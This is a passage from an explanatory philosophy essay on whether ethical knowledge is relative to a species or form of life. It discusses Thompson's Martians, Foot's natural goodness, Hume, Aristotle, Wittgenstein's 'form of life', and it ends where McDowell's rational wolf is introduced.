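# Whether ethical knowledge is relative to a form of life

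## What it would mean for ethics to depend on a form of life

Most people think they know that cruelty is bad, for example, or that someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it. Philosophers disagree about whom such ethical knowledge applies to. Some think it is knowledge of how human beings live and act well, so rational beings of another kind might have other virtues and other reasons. Others think the basic requirements of ethics hold for anything that can reason, whatever its body, needs or history. The phrase "form of life", as used in this dispute, comes from the twentieth-century philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used it for the shared activities and reactions within which words and judgements make sense. Since philosophers have no other species that talks and reasons to examine, they have argued largely by imagining such species.

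Suppose a Martian thinks, speaks and acts for reasons, and lives among others that do the same. It tells a neighbour, in words a human interpreter would translate as "I promise", that it will help mend the neighbour's roof. The next day it stays at home, only because it would rather do that. Has it done wrong?

### Four ways in which the answer might depend on Mars

Suppose that everyone on Mars understands such words to lapse at nightfall, and that the neighbour never counted on any help and had made other arrangements. Then the Martian has probably done nothing wrong, and a human moralist can agree without giving up any principle. The human verdict rests roughly on the principle that one should not let down people whom one has led to rely on one. The Martian has not done this, so the same principle leads to a different verdict. Such **dependence on circumstances**, where one principle leads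 to different verdicts because the facts differ, is not yet relativism. A single ethics for all rational beings can and should vary its verdicts with the facts.

In the original case, the neighbour did rely on the promise, the rain came in, and the Martian knew that it would. Someone who believes in **relativity of standards** thinks that the basic principles of good action differ from one kind of rational being to another. They can still hold that the Martian did nothing wrong, because the principle about reliance is for humans and Martians may have no such principle. This view follows how people judge eyesight. In *The Representation of Life*, an essay first published in 1995, the philosopher Michael Thompson illustrates a suggestion of Philippa Foot's with a house cat that cannot see a tomato ripening. Nothing is wrong with the cat's sight, though something would be wrong with a human's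 if it had the same limit. Thompson asks why practical reason, the capacity to act on thoughts about what there is reason to do, should be any different.

There is a trick that seems to turn relativity of standards back into mere dependence on circumstances. Write down the principle "act as a good member of your kind acts", and count the agent's kind among the circumstances. Now there is one principle again, with two verdicts. But the trick achieves little. The human and the Martian could both accept the formula, and neither could learn from it whether to go and mend the roof. Each would first have to know what a good member of its own kind does, which is exactly where the two may differ. So the thing to ask of any proposed common principle is whether it does some work in reaching the verdict, as the principle about reliance does. (The line will not always be sharp, and some of the best-known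 imagined cases fall close to it.)

**Relativity of subject matter** is a claim about what words stand for. The human says "That was wrong", and the Martian thinks it over and answers "It was not wrong." If the claim is true, they have not contradicted each other, because the Martian word that the interpreter translates as "wrong" stands for something else. Two people can likewise say "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry" and both be right. The question about the roof then becomes two questions. The Martian may well have done wrong in the human sense of the word but has not in the Martian sense, and there is no third sense that would make one of them right and the other mistaken.

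Relativity of subject matter is distinct from relativity of standards, and either can be true without the other. A human could hold that "wrong", as humans mean it, applies to promise-breakers on every planet, and grant that Martians use their nearest word for a different purpose. The subject matter would then be relative, but there would be a single standard. Standards alone would be relative if humans and Martians shared one concept of wrongdoing and agreed that it fits the human promise-breaker but not the Martian one, much as a doctor and a vet can agree that different animals have different healthy temperatures.

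Finally, someone might think that the Martian either did wrong or did not, but that a human is badly placed to tell which. **Relativity of access** is the claim that only those who share a life can know some of the ethical truths about it. In its strong form, outsiders cannot know these truths at all, while in a weaker form they can learn through long study what the Martians know from living as they do. Neither form settles how many ethical standards there are. Even someone who believes in one ethics for the whole universe could accept relativity of access for some matters, for instance if what loyalty requires between two Martians depended on things that only a Martian could notice.

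None of these claims is about which creatures deserve moral consideration. A person can think that cruelty to dogs is seriously wrong and also think that it is wrong by a standard for human beings.

### A different question from cultural relativism

Cultural relativists also tie moral knowledge to a way of living, but to that of a smaller group, a single culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives the example of someone from a culture in which women must veil their faces in public, who defends the practice against someone from a culture without it. According to the cultural relativist, each of them knows what is acceptable in their own culture.

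Thompson entirely rejects the idea that morality is local custom, yet still thinks that ethics extends no further than the human species. He suggests that, whatever role varied customs may have, there could also be a more general standard of rationality shared by all humans. On this view, if justice belongs to the life characteristic of humans, then a human who gives it no weight reasons badly wherever he grew up. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, reaches a similar position by appealing to feeling. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he thinks it probable that the final verdict on a character or an action rests on an inner feeling that nature has made universal among human beings.

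The two questions also call for different evidence. The Stanford entry reports considerable psychological and anthropological support for a small set of values that people everywhere espouse: benevolence, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority, purity and freedom. It adds that people interpret and rank these values differently, so many disputes remain. If the findings hold up, they count against the bolder kinds of cultural relativism. They do not bear on the question about the Martian, since the researchers studied only humans. Disagreement between human cultures does not show that Martians would have standards of their own either, since it might only show that some humans are mistaken.

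The difference shows in the case of a Martian hatchling that a family in Lisbon raises as its own. A cultural relativist should say that Lisbon's standards are now the hatchling's. Someone who ties ethics to the species need not agree, and might think that the family, though well-meaning, had trained it to live by rules that suit another kind of creature.

In 1912 G. E. Moore argued against cultural relativism that if each party to a moral dispute were talking only about his own culture, the two would not be disagreeing, yet they obviously are. The Stanford entry finds that this fails as a general refutation, because a relativist can follow Charles Stevenson and treat moral judgements as expressions of attitude, and people can disagree in attitude without contradicting each other. According to the entry, the argument does succeed against a relativist who wants both parties to have knowledge.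 It is less clear how well the argument works for the human and the Martian, because Moore relied on the disagreement being obvious. Two people who argue about the veil have usually argued about other things before and know what it would be to settle one of them. The human and the Martian have only an interpreter's decision to translate a certain Martian word as "wrong", and that decision is what is in doubt. So relativity of subject matter is harder to dismiss between species than between cultures, but that is not enough to show that it is true.

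### "Form of life" and "life form"

In German, a single word, *Lebensform*, has served for both "form of life" and "life form". According to Hacker, in *Forms of Life*, the expression goes back to about 1800. A book from 1806 referred to the life form of a heavenly body, and by 1840 physiologists were using the word for kinds of animal life. Wittgenstein took over an ordinary expression and used it rarely. Hacker finds it three times in the *Philosophical Investigations* and denies that it is a pivotal concept there. Boncompagni (2015), in *Elucidating Forms of Life*, counts five uses, including the plural, and reports a common opinion that it is one of the most important issues in Wittgenstein's later philosophy.

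With so little text to go on, interpreters disagree widely about what the phrase covers. Tejedor (2015), in *Tractarian Form as the Precursor to Forms of Life*, describes one group who take it as a biological notion that distinguishes humans from other animals, and another who take it as a cultural one. Van Brakel, in *Form(s) Of Life*, records an argument for the biological reading that humans have one natural history and so one form of life, distinct from those of cattle, fish or dogs. Hacker, by contrast, writes of interlocking language-games (Wittgenstein's term for activities that involve using words) that together make up a way of living, or a culture. Moyal-Sharrock (2015), in *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life, Patterns of Life, and Ways of Living*, thinks Wittgenstein meant both, with one human form of life that includes innumerable forms of human life.

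Williams, in *The Human Form of Life*, lists two separate disputes about whether the phrase "form of life" is biological or cultural, and whether there is one human form of life or many. The second matters more for ethics, because an ethics that depends on a form of life is at least close to cultural relativism if there are many human forms of life, but not if there is only one.

Thompson's "life form" is narrower and less flexible. An organism's life form is the kind of living thing it is, and one describes it by saying how such things live. Thompson calls these descriptions natural-historical judgements. An example is "the cat has four legs", which remains true although some cats have three. An organism's upbringing does not affect which life form it has. In *Apprehending Human Form*, Thompson even denies that creatures exactly like humans would be human if they had arisen independently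 on a planet exactly like Earth. On his account, these "twin humans" would have a life form of their own.

So two groups can share a life form without sharing a form of life, and vice versa. Two human societies with very different practices share a life form but, on the cultural reading of Wittgenstein, have different forms of life. Humans and twin humans have different life forms, but they do and say all the same things and react in all the same ways, so it is at least tempting to say that they share a form of life. Thompson thinks the notions are alike in one respect. An appeal to a life form is not an appeal to what most of its bearers happen to do, and he asks readers of Wittgenstein to distinguish in the same way between a form of life and the community of people who share it.

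The difference explains why philosophers who start from one notion or the other use different examples. If ethics depends on a life form, the natural example is reasoning animals of another kind. It makes sense to suppose them as intelligent and articulate as humans, so that only their kind could explain a difference in their reasons. If ethics depends on shared activities and reactions, a human stranger is just as good an example. The questions are then how much the stranger could understand, and how much people must agree in their judgements to mean the same things by their words.

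### Fish, gods and superior beings

The idea that ethics might concern only one kind of being is much older than either phrase. Aristotle raises it in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he distinguishes philosophic wisdom, knowledge of the highest things, from practical wisdom, which he defines as a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to human goods. He observes that what is white or straight is always the same, but what is healthy or good is different for humans and for fish, so everyone would agree that what is wise is always the same while what is practically wise varies. He concludes that there is no one wisdom about the good of all animals, any more than there is one art of medicine for everything that exists. He also notes that people credit even some lower animals with practical wisdom, namely those that show foresight about their own lives.

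Aristotle is arguing here that practical wisdom cannot be the best kind of knowledge, since man is not the best thing in the world. He is not defending relativism, and he uses the fish as a premise that he expects nobody to contest. The fact that fish need different things from humans shows only that what they need depends on their circumstances. Aristotle seems to make the stronger claim that the good itself differs, not just the means to it. But fish do not deliberate about how to live, so the example cannot show that two kinds of *reasoning* being would have different standards.

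Aristotle's gods reason, but in Book X of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he asks whether we should ascribe just acts to them. Everyone supposes the gods to be happy above all others, he says, yet they would seem absurd if they made contracts and returned deposits. He raises the same question about brave acts, such as confronting danger. He concludes that perfect happiness lies in contemplation. A person who contemplates also chooses to act virtuously, but does so as a human being living among others.

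This comes closer to relativity of standards, though a defender of one universal ethics has a reply. The principle that one should return deposits may hold for gods too, even though they never apply it because they never take deposits. Aristotle's gods differ from humans in their circumstances, and the example gives no way to tell whether they also differ in their standards. The Martian example is better in this respect, because the Martian has neighbours and both makes and breaks promises.

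Hume reluctantly concluded that morality is limited to the human species. In the spring of 1740, while preparing the last volume of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, on morals, he was consulting Francis Hutcheson, professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow. The two agreed that moral judgements express disinterested feeling and do not report facts. Their opponents were rationalists, whom Hume describes in the *Treatise* as believing in eternal measures of right and wrong that are the same for every rational being and bind even God. In his letter to Hutcheson of 16 March, he copies out a passage comparing virtue and vice to sounds, colours, heat and cold, as perceptions in the mind and not qualities in objects, and asks whether he has put it too strongly. He then says he wishes he could avoid the conclusion that, if morality rests on sentiment alone, "it regards only human nature and human life."

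Hume argues that reason is the same in all rational beings, so if it determined morality, morality would be the same for all of them too. But only experience could assure humans that other beings share their sentiments, and humans have no experience of superior beings. He adds that those beings gave humans moral sentiments for the conduct of life, just as they gave them bodily sensations, which the superior beings themselves lack. He calls the consequences momentous. For example, a believer who calls God good may be using a word that does not apply beyond humankind.

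Most of this argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hume draws. If nobody has any experience of superior beings, nobody is entitled to say whether they share human sentiments. Only the comparison with bodily sensations supports anything stronger, and he asserts it without argument. It is also unclear which kind of relativity he has in mind. In the passage he copied out for Hutcheson, he writes that people who call an action vicious mean only that, because of their own nature, they feel blame towards it. That sounds like relativity of subject matter, which is open to Moore's objection. But his worry about superior beings could equally be that they have different standards.

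Hume makes clear that ethics can depend on human nature in a way quite unlike Aristotle's. Aristotle starts from the good of a kind and takes wisdom to be knowledge of that good, whereas Hume starts from feeling. On Hume's view, a Martian that shared human feelings would presumably share human morality, whatever its biology. This may be why Thompson groups the usual Humean theories of practical reason with Kant's, as theories whose principles would apply to humans and Martians alike. On a theory that every agent should effectively pursue whatever it cares about, the same principle applies to all agents, and what each agent cares about is one of the circumstances in which it applies.

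Later philosophers have tested these claims on more exact cases. Thompson's Martians and a wolf that acquires reason test relativity of standards. Kant's moral law, which would also bind the inhabitants of other planets, tests it from the opposite side. Darwin's hive bees raise the question of whether a different evolution would produce different standards or only different circumstances. If two species each trust their own moral sense, there is the further question of whether either could know that it is right. Moral Twin Earth and a race of pebble sorters test relativity of subject matter, and the case of a visitor to a closed society tests relativity of access. An encounter in which humans and aliens injure one another challenges the idea that each kind has its own standards. Mutants and altered humans make it harder to hold that it is always clear which kind a being belongs to.

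## Thompson's Martians and ethics as knowledge of the human life form

Thompson's lecture *Apprehending Human Form*, published in 2004, gives the fullest statement of the view that ethics extends no further than the human species. He defends an approach that Rosalind Hursthouse had set out in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) and Foot in *Natural Goodness* (2001). Foot claims that one kind of evaluation applies only to living things, and that moral judgements include evaluations of this kind. A living thing, or a part or activity of it, has **natural goodness** if it is good by the standard of its own life form. According to **neo-Aristotelian naturalism**, the view that all three share, moral goodness is the natural goodness of the human will. Much of the groundwork is an account of how people think about living things in general, which begins with the example of a jellyfish.

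### The umbrella jelly

Suppose an expert on jellyfish visits a reef and finds a tiny specimen with an unusual number of mouths, very short tentacles and a thin upper part, or bell, that spreads over the rest like an umbrella. At first she takes it for a deformed cross jelly, a species she knows, and wonders whether some pollutant has stunted it. Then she finds that the reef is full of them, and so is a second reef too far away for the same pollution to reach. She decides that this is a new kind of jellyfish and names it the umbrella jelly.

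She can now make five forms of judgement, which Thompson labels A to E. If neo-Aristotelian naturalism is true, these judgements have moral counterparts, and the right-hand column gives examples.

| Form of judgement | About the jelly | About a human agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Life form attribution | This is an umbrella jelly. | Ana is a human being. |
| B. Natural-historical judgement | The umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles. | Human beings treat a promise as a reason. |
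| C. Vital description | This jelly is swimming upwards. | Ana is going next door because she promised to. |
| D. Judgement of natural goodness or defect | This jelly is defective, in that it lacks a tentacle. | Ana reasons badly, in that her promises count for nothing with her. |
| E. Judgement of natural standard | An umbrella jelly is defective if it lacks a tentacle. | A human being reasons badly if promises count for nothing with him. |

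These forms depend on one another. The expert can say that a certain organ in a specimen is a reproductive organ, even if this jelly has never bred and she is about to dissect it. She can't tell this from the specimen alone, so she relies on what she knows about how umbrella jellies live. Thompson thinks almost everything people say about an individual organism involves its life form in this way. Even to say where the jelly ends, the expert has to know whether the things hanging from its bell are tentacles or parasites.

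The first specimen shows that the standard for judging an organism depends on the life form it is placed under. The specimen was badly deformed when considered as a cross jelly. Once the expert reclassified it as an umbrella jelly, it counted as sound, apart perhaps from a few broken tentacles, although the specimen itself had not changed.

### Why 144 is not an average

The statement "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles" does not summarize what the expert counted. Tentacles break, and Thompson points out that 144 is probably not the average number that mature umbrella jellies have had at any time. His example of the eggs is more striking. The expert writes in her monograph that the umbrella jelly lays hundreds of eggs, and that the egg grows into a polyp and the polyp into the mature, bell-shaped stage. Yet the population has stayed roughly stable for generations. If each adult lays 400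 eggs, say, only one or two of them on average can grow up to replace their parents. So more than 99% of eggs never develop as the expert describes, but her description is still correct.

Foot credits Thompson with this idea, which he took from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview with Voorhoeve (2009), Foot uses the sentence "Humans have 32 teeth." Very few humans have 32, so the sentence cannot mean that all or most humans do, and it clearly means more than that some do.

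*The Representation of Life* adds a logical test for telling natural-historical judgements from statistical claims. If bobcats breed in spring and bobcats nurse their young, it follows that bobcats do both. Statistical claims do not combine in this way. If 60% of the people in a town own a dog and 60% own a bicycle, then most own a dog and most own a bicycle, but as few as 20% may own both. Natural-historical judgements can be combined into a long, true description of the bobcat that no actual bobcat fits, because none is perfect.

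Adding a qualification such as "if nothing interferes" to the judgement does not explain our knowledge of how an animal lives because, as Thompson argues, nobody can say what counts as interference without already having that knowledge. A bobcat cub dies if its mother leaves it alone and thrives if she nurses it. One could describe her nursing as interfering with what would otherwise happen to the cub, and this description is wrong only because bobcats nurse their young.

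He also rejects the suggestion that "the horse has four legs" means that horses *ought* to have four legs. He thinks that how a kind lives explains what is wrong with an individual, not the reverse. We may infer "this S is defective in that it is not F" from "the S is F" and "this S is not F". By contrast, if most people in a town own a dog, someone without one is slightly odd, but there is nothing wrong with him.

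As it stands, under this rule too many things count as defects. Foot told Voorhoeve about the blue tits in her garden, which have a small blue patch that, as far as she knew, does nothing for them. A blue tit without the patch would be odd but not defective, whereas a peacock needs its coloured tail to get a mate. So for Foot, lacking a feature is a defect only if the feature has a role in the life of the species. Moosavi writes in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection* that for plants and animals, that life consists roughly of staying alive and reproducing, which each species does in its own way.

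Foot admits some vagueness about how far the standard changes with circumstances. Foxes that live in cities need speed less than their ancestors did. But a predator in a zoo may be better off tame, even if its tameness is still a defect.

### From good sight to a good will

What counts as a defect depends on the kind of living thing, as with the house cat and the ripening tomato. A gait that would be lame in a hare is healthy in a tortoise. Thompson applies this to the will and practical reason. Like sight, they are powers of a living thing, so we can judge whether they are working well only by the standard of its life form. To call Ana unjust is to say that her will or practical reason is working badly by the standard of the human life form.

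This would solve a problem about the authority of morality. Someone who complains that Ana broke a rule of etiquette seems to appeal only to convention, which she may have no reason to care about, whereas someone who complains that she acted unjustly seems to be talking about reasons she really has. The naturalist can explain the difference. A person's reasons are those she takes into account when she reasons well, and for a human, reasoning well includes giving weight to justice. Human nature contains no such standard for etiquette.

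Foot argues that justice belongs to human nature because it is what she calls an Aristotelian necessity, something on which a way of life depends. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot a Snapshot* quotes her example of a stranger who comes upon us while we are asleep. Human life depends on his not thinking it all right to kill us or take the tools we need for the next day's work.

The example makes it plausible that humans need justice, but it does not yet support relativity of standards. Suppose that Martians never sleep and have no tools. A Martian then has no occasion to rob a sleeper, but this difference from humans may only reflect different circumstances. Humans and Martians could both accept a principle against wrecking what another's life depends on, and the verdicts about both species would rest partly on that principle. Relativity of standards requires a species whose members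 do depend on one another in such ways, but whose sound members give that fact no weight, or at least not the kind of weight that just humans give it.

### Immoralism about the Martians

Thompson thinks there could be such a species. He begins with Thrasymachus and Callicles, two characters in Plato's dialogues who argue that justice is mere convention and that humans who take it seriously are worse for it. On their view, the just person is like a bonsai, stunted by training. Anscombe, Foot and Hursthouse think instead that the unjust person is twisted. Thompson agrees with them about humans, but he thinks they should grant that Callicles and Thrasymachus might be exactly right about Martians. The practical life of a sufficiently alien species might have a fundamentally different structure, with no place for justice, even though its members made objective judgements and used concepts as humans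 do.

On Thompson's view, the Martian who promised to help mend a neighbour's roof and stayed at home may still have done wrong. Martians may have a virtue much like human justice, in which case this one may be a poor specimen. But a human cannot reach that verdict from his own knowledge of why promises matter, because this is knowledge about humans. Thompson writes that "the mind goes blank" when we ask what would count as a reason for a Martian.

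A believer in one universal ethics could accept that humans do not know what Martian virtue is, since humans are ignorant of many things that are the same everywhere. The argument against a universal standard therefore depends on the comparison with sight. There is good sight in a hawk and good sight in a human, but no further standard of good sight in general. If practical reason is like this, there is no general standard for humans to be ignorant of. Thompson does not claim to prove that it is, and his stated aim is to remove objections to views of this sort.

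The view is still strict about disputes between humans. Foot told Voorhoeve that she turned to moral philosophy because of the news from the concentration camps in 1945. The leading theories of the day treated moral judgements as expressions of attitude, and she thought that they left no substance in saying to a Nazi, "But we are right, and you are wrong". Relativity to a life form does not bring that problem back, because a Nazi is a human being, and the human standard applies to him whatever he feels or was taught. Against a Martian who did the same things, though, she could not say on the same grounds that it had reasoned badly. (Whether a human and a Martian could even wrong one another is a further question.)

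### "Human" and "I"

With his claim about the concept *human*, Thompson moves the argument from standards to subject matter. He starts with the word "I". Someone who thinks "I have a wounded knee" does not need to observe himself to pick out the right person, because the thought is about whoever thinks it. In the same way, each thinker can pick out a life form as "the life form I bear" without observing anything. He may know very little about this life form, not even how many teeth or bones go with it, but he cannot have picked out the wrong one.

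Thompson thinks that anything that thinks must have a life form. In his view, thinking is as much an activity of a living thing as eating or breathing, and such activities depend on the life form of whatever engages in them.

He then proposes that the concept *human*, as humans have it, works in this way. It refers to the life form that shows itself in the very thought that uses the concept. A Martian could have a concept with the same role, but it would refer to the Martian life form, just as "I" refers to the Martian when a Martian thinks it.

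Thompson's claim is better understood as one about a way of thinking that each reasoning species has of its own kind. It cannot be quite right as a claim about the English word "human", which does not change its reference with the speaker as "I" does. A Martian who said "I am cold" in English would be talking about itself, but if it said "humans have 32 teeth" it would be talking about the inhabitants of Earth. A Martian who had studied humans would therefore have two concepts, one of "my kind", which it had without observation, and another of the species it had studied.

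Relativity of subject matter also needs the premise that basic ethical judgements are implicitly about the thinker's own life form. Thompson attributes this premise to the naturalist. Moral philosophers often write that "one" has a reason to do something, but they rarely ask how far "one" extends. The naturalist answers that it extends, at most, to the life form that shows itself in the thought. So if a human thinks that one has reason to keep a promise, and a Martian thinks, in the matching way, that one does not, both thoughts can be true, because the first is about humans and the second is about Martians.

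The point is even clearer with twin humans, the duplicates of humans that evolved independently on another planet. They share every human virtue, so the two standards require the same things, and both species accept the same ethical sentences. But when a twin human thinks that one has reason to keep a promise, it is thinking about twin humans, whereas a human who would put the thought in the same words is thinking about humans.

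This relativity of subject matter does not go very deep, however. If one person says "I am hungry" and another answers "You are not hungry", they contradict each other. The human and the Martian can also contradict each other if they name the life form and ask whether *Martians* have reason to keep promises. They can also share the idea of a standard for a kind of reasoning being, since Thompson thinks Martian philosophers could accept the general part of his theory unchanged. Once the human and the Martian have said which life form they mean, the only relativity left is relativity of standards.

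### Knowing the human form from within

Thompson also claims that humans know some things about the human life form without observing humans. He starts from the knowledge people have of their own actions. For example, someone gets up from the kitchen table to put a camera away, and she knows that she is taking it upstairs. She could be mistaken, for instance if the house has no upstairs. But if she is right, she did not find out by watching herself, since there is almost nothing to watch yet. Someone else could learn the same fact by seeing her on the stairs with the camera. Thompson concludes that there are two forms of knowledge here, "but not two things known."

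He then moves from the individual to the life form. The capacity for pain, unlike a scar, cannot be peculiar to one person. Thompson argues that nothing can be in pain unless a capacity for pain belongs to its life form, just as nobody can be doing long division without knowing a method of calculation. So someone who is in pain can work out, by reflection alone, that humans are a kind of thing that can feel pain. A Martian could learn the same fact through a telescope. Thompson suggests that ethical knowledge might be another kind of knowledge from within, which humans acquire through upbringing and practice rather than by studying the species. He claims only to have made a little room for this idea.

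This implies relativity of access in a weak form, since humans have a way of knowing about human life that Martians lack. It is harder to say whether Martians could learn about human virtue in some other way. Thompson allows them to observe only capacities, such as thought or the ability to feel pain. If a Martian with a telescope wanted to know whether justice belongs to sound human reasoning, it would see people both keep and break promises. Counting would not help, for the same reason that it did not help with the eggs. The jellyfish expert could rely on how the animal's parts serve its growth and reproduction, but looking for how the parts fit together would not settle the question about justice, because Callicles and Foot each have a picture of human life in which they do. According to Thompson, even humans can judge which practical thoughts are characteristic of humans only by using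 their own basic judgements about what counts as a reason. Martians cannot use those judgements, at least not as their own.

In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, a short discussion of Foot's book, Thompson goes further and denies that close study of human life is the proper way to discover the place of justice in it. He holds that this knowledge must come from inside. If so, a Martian who can only study human life closely seems unable to gain it, and humans seem unable to know Martian virtue for the same reason.

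But his comparison with sight suggests the opposite. He writes that humans have no more insight into Martian reasons than into Martian eyesight. Zoologists have learned a great deal about what good sight is in hawks and bees by studying them, so ignorance of that sort can be overcome. The Martian could also ask humans what they count as a reason, whereas the jellyfish expert could not ask jellyfish anything. It might then learn the human standard without being moved by it. Thompson does not say whether this would be enough, so his view supports the weak form of relativity of access and leaves the strong form open.

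### Three layers of Foot's view

In *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, Thompson divides Foot's theory into three layers, each of which presupposes the one before. This division also makes it easier to see what Foot can give up while keeping the relativity to a form of life.

He calls the first logical Footianism. It includes the account of life forms and natural defect, and it adds that practical reason could be a characteristic power of a life form, as sight is. Which ways of reasoning about action are possible and sound then depends on the life form. Thompson thinks that all practical reason must include instrumental reasoning, as when someone fetches a ladder to reach the roof. On whether a species could reason only in this way, taking all its aims from appetite, he writes, "I don't see why not." He calls this a Humean form of life. In another species, an individual might do something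 simply because it had promised to, whether or not this served some further aim. So he rejects both the claim that practical reason is purely instrumental in every possible species and Kant's claim that it is more than instrumental in every possible species.

Local Footianism is the claim that humans are in fact a species whose reasoning is not only instrumental. The evidence is that people call choices reasonable or unreasonable, and advise one another, without asking about the agent's aims. Someone could accept the first layer and reject this one by holding that humans reason only about means, though Martians might not.

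Substantive Footianism, the third layer, holds that a soundly reasoning human acts on considerations of justice, benevolence and prudence, among others, even when they conflict with other aims. Callicles accepts the first two layers but rejects this one, as does the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes on Thompson's reading. Thompson says there might be species about which Callicles or Hobbes would be right, if such forms of life are coherent at all.

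The relativity comes from the logical layer. The other two layers are only about humans, so a critic could refute both without showing that there is one standard for every reasoning species. If Callicles were right about humans, Foot's list of human virtues would be wrong, but Martians could still have a different list. A believer in universal ethics therefore has to attack the logical layer, which is less well defended than the others. Thompson supports it by drawing the parallel with sight and saying that he sees no reason why a purely instrumental species should be impossible. But his not seeing a reason is weak evidence that there is none, and Kant claims to have an argument that practical reason always involves more than instrumental reasoning.

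### Is practical reason like eyesight?

Much therefore depends on the comparison with sight, and the obvious objection is that reason is a very different sort of power. *The Representation of Life* replies that sight is also very different from the growth of a plant, yet the standard depends on the species in both cases. It is unclear why the further difference between sight and reason should make the standard for reason independent of the species. Thompson grants that the relation between a stupid action and the human life form is far more complex than the relation between a pale, spindly geranium and the geranium life form, but he denies that this shows there is no such relation.

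This is a good answer to someone who says only that reason is different, but a critic can say how it is different. A human can ask whether to live as humans do, while a hawk cannot ask whether to see as hawks do. John McDowell presses this criticism against Foot with the case of a wolf that acquires reason. Some standards of thought also do not seem to vary with the species. If the roof leaks whenever it rains, and it is raining, then the roof is leaking, and a Martian who denied this would be mistaken. Thompson himself thinks that instrumental reasoning is found wherever there is practical reason. The dispute is about whether standards of justice are general in this way or vary with the species, as standards of sight do.

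Hursthouse makes a larger concession. Settegast explains in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* that Hursthouse judges social animals by how well their features serve four ends: survival, the continuance of the species, characteristic enjoyment and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of the group. In her view, human reason does not add a fifth end, but it changes how these four apply. Nature largely settles how most animals pursue these ends. Humans, however, can question any way of living they find themselves in and change it for a reason, so there is no long list of things that humans characteristically do. She evaluates a human being mainly by how good his reasons are.

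On this version of the view, Martians may be less alien than Thompson imagines. If they were social animals capable of enjoyment and pain, Hursthouse's scheme would assess them by the same four ends as humans, and their reasons would have to fit those ends too. Many differences between human and Martian virtue would then seem to result from differences in circumstances. The clearest exception would be a species of solitary reasoners, which would have no group to keep in good order. Justice would plausibly have little or no place in its life.

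Other critics have asked why the standard should come from the species and not from a wider concept, such as that of a person. According to Settegast, Hursthouse replies that the bare idea of a person, a self-conscious being, has too little content to yield a standard of goodness. She also regards becoming a person as part of human development, and so as subject to the human standard. The first reply matters more here because, if it is right, no ethics can bind all reasoning beings just because they reason. But Kantians deny that the idea of a person has too little content, so the claim needs an argument.

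### Does the view turn ethics into biology?

If "the human life form" means the species that biologists study, then biologists should be the ones to say what is good in it. This looks like a serious problem for the view that ethics is knowledge of the human life form. Moosavi reports that critics including Millgram and Andreou cite research according to which traits such as infanticide and the drive for dominance have a biological function. Some scholars dispute the research, but Moosavi thinks this does not help much, because it would be surprising if better research happened to match what people independently believe about justice.

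Two defenders of Foot, Micah Lott and John Hacker-Wright, deny that the research is relevant. Lott argues that humans characteristically pursue their ends by using practical reason, so knowing what is naturally good in a human requires knowing what makes an action justified. On his view, the person who knows this is someone with practical wisdom rather than a biologist.

Thompson had already argued for the same conclusion in another way. He says the charge of biologism rests on the assumptions that the concept *human* comes from observation and that observation is the only source of general knowledge about human life. His comparison with "I" and his account of knowledge from within are meant to refute these assumptions. He also answers those who cite the bloody course of history as evidence against natural human justice. He replies that almost every umbrella jelly that ever lived starved,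 was eaten or died against a rock, yet these deaths are not evidence against the monograph's account of how the species lives.

Moosavi thinks such replies create a problem for neo-Aristotelians, who want to show that moral goodness is part of nature by treating it as a case of a goodness also found in oaks and peacocks. If they define natural goodness by biological function, it is clearly natural but unlikely to match morality. Defining human natural goodness by what a wise person would count as a good reason makes it match morality, but then it is no longer obviously natural. She thinks the problem may be solvable, and recommends looking for a real continuity between the norms of virtue and the norms biologists need in order to understand organisms. She thinks recent work in biology on the concept of an organism could help.

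Her dilemma is about naturalism, but relativity raises a similar difficulty. The most straightforward reason to expect Martians to have other virtues is that they evolved differently and stay alive in a different way. This reason is much weaker once the naturalist has said that biology does not settle what is good in a human, and that humans know it by exercising practical reason, because Martians exercise practical reason too. Knowing something from within also does not tell us how widely it holds. A person in pain can conclude that humans feel pain, but she learns nothing about whether Martians do. Similarly, someone who sees from within that a promise gives her a reason has not yet learned whether it would give a Martian one. Thompson limits the scope of that person's thought to the life form that makes it a thought at all. A Kantian can agree that every thinker has some life form and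 still hold that the standard comes from thinking as such.

### The charge of circularity

Suppose someone asks Foot why humans should be just, and she answers that justice belongs to sound human life. If she bases this answer on her judgement that just people reason well, her argument seems circular.

Hursthouse accepts that we cannot test an ethical outlook from outside it. According to Settegast, she borrows an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath, of sailors who must repair their ship at sea, one plank at a time. People can test any one of their ethical beliefs against the others and replace it if it does not fit, and in time they might replace them all. This leaves room for criticism, even of prejudices that everyone around them shares.

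Thompson says more bluntly that confidence in justice must, at a certain level, be groundless. He compares this confidence with Kant's "fact of reason", the awareness of the moral law that Kant takes as given. In his view, humans in general treat justice as a source of reasons, and this is part of what makes human life the kind of life it is. It is therefore also part of what makes it true that justice gives humans reasons. He adds that the same would hold for a species that lived by the principles of Callicles.

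The circle is less harmful than it looks when everyone shares the same starting points, as the sailors do, but arguing within it gives little help against Callicles. He is human, so the fact that he scorns justice does not make his scorn sound. He will answer that humans are naturally as he describes them, and that most have been under a spell since childhood. Foot will say that he is the one whose upbringing went wrong. Neither can settle the question by appealing to what most people do, since natural-historical judgements are not statistical, or by handing it to biologists. On Thompson's view one of them is right, but both can defend their positions only with judgements that come from upbringing and reflection. The Martian case makes this more uncomfortable, because a Martian in a Calliclean species would be right to trust its contempt for justice and Callicles would be wrong to trust his,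 though the two might feel equally sure.

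## The rational wolf and whether reason frees a being from its nature

Wolves hunt in packs, and each wolf eats badly if its pack hunts badly. In "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995), the philosopher John McDowell imagines that wolves acquire reason. Suppose one of them feels the usual urge to join the hunt but can now ask why it should. It has noticed that the others can usually bring down an elk without it, and that a wolf that stays behind can still push its way to the carcass.

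McDowell uses the rational wolf to question whether facts about a species can give any member of it a reason to act. His target was Foot. Her *Natural Goodness* had not yet come out, but Hendley (2009) notes in *Reassuring Ourselves of the Reality of Ethical Reasons* that McDowell's essay attacks the book's basic position.

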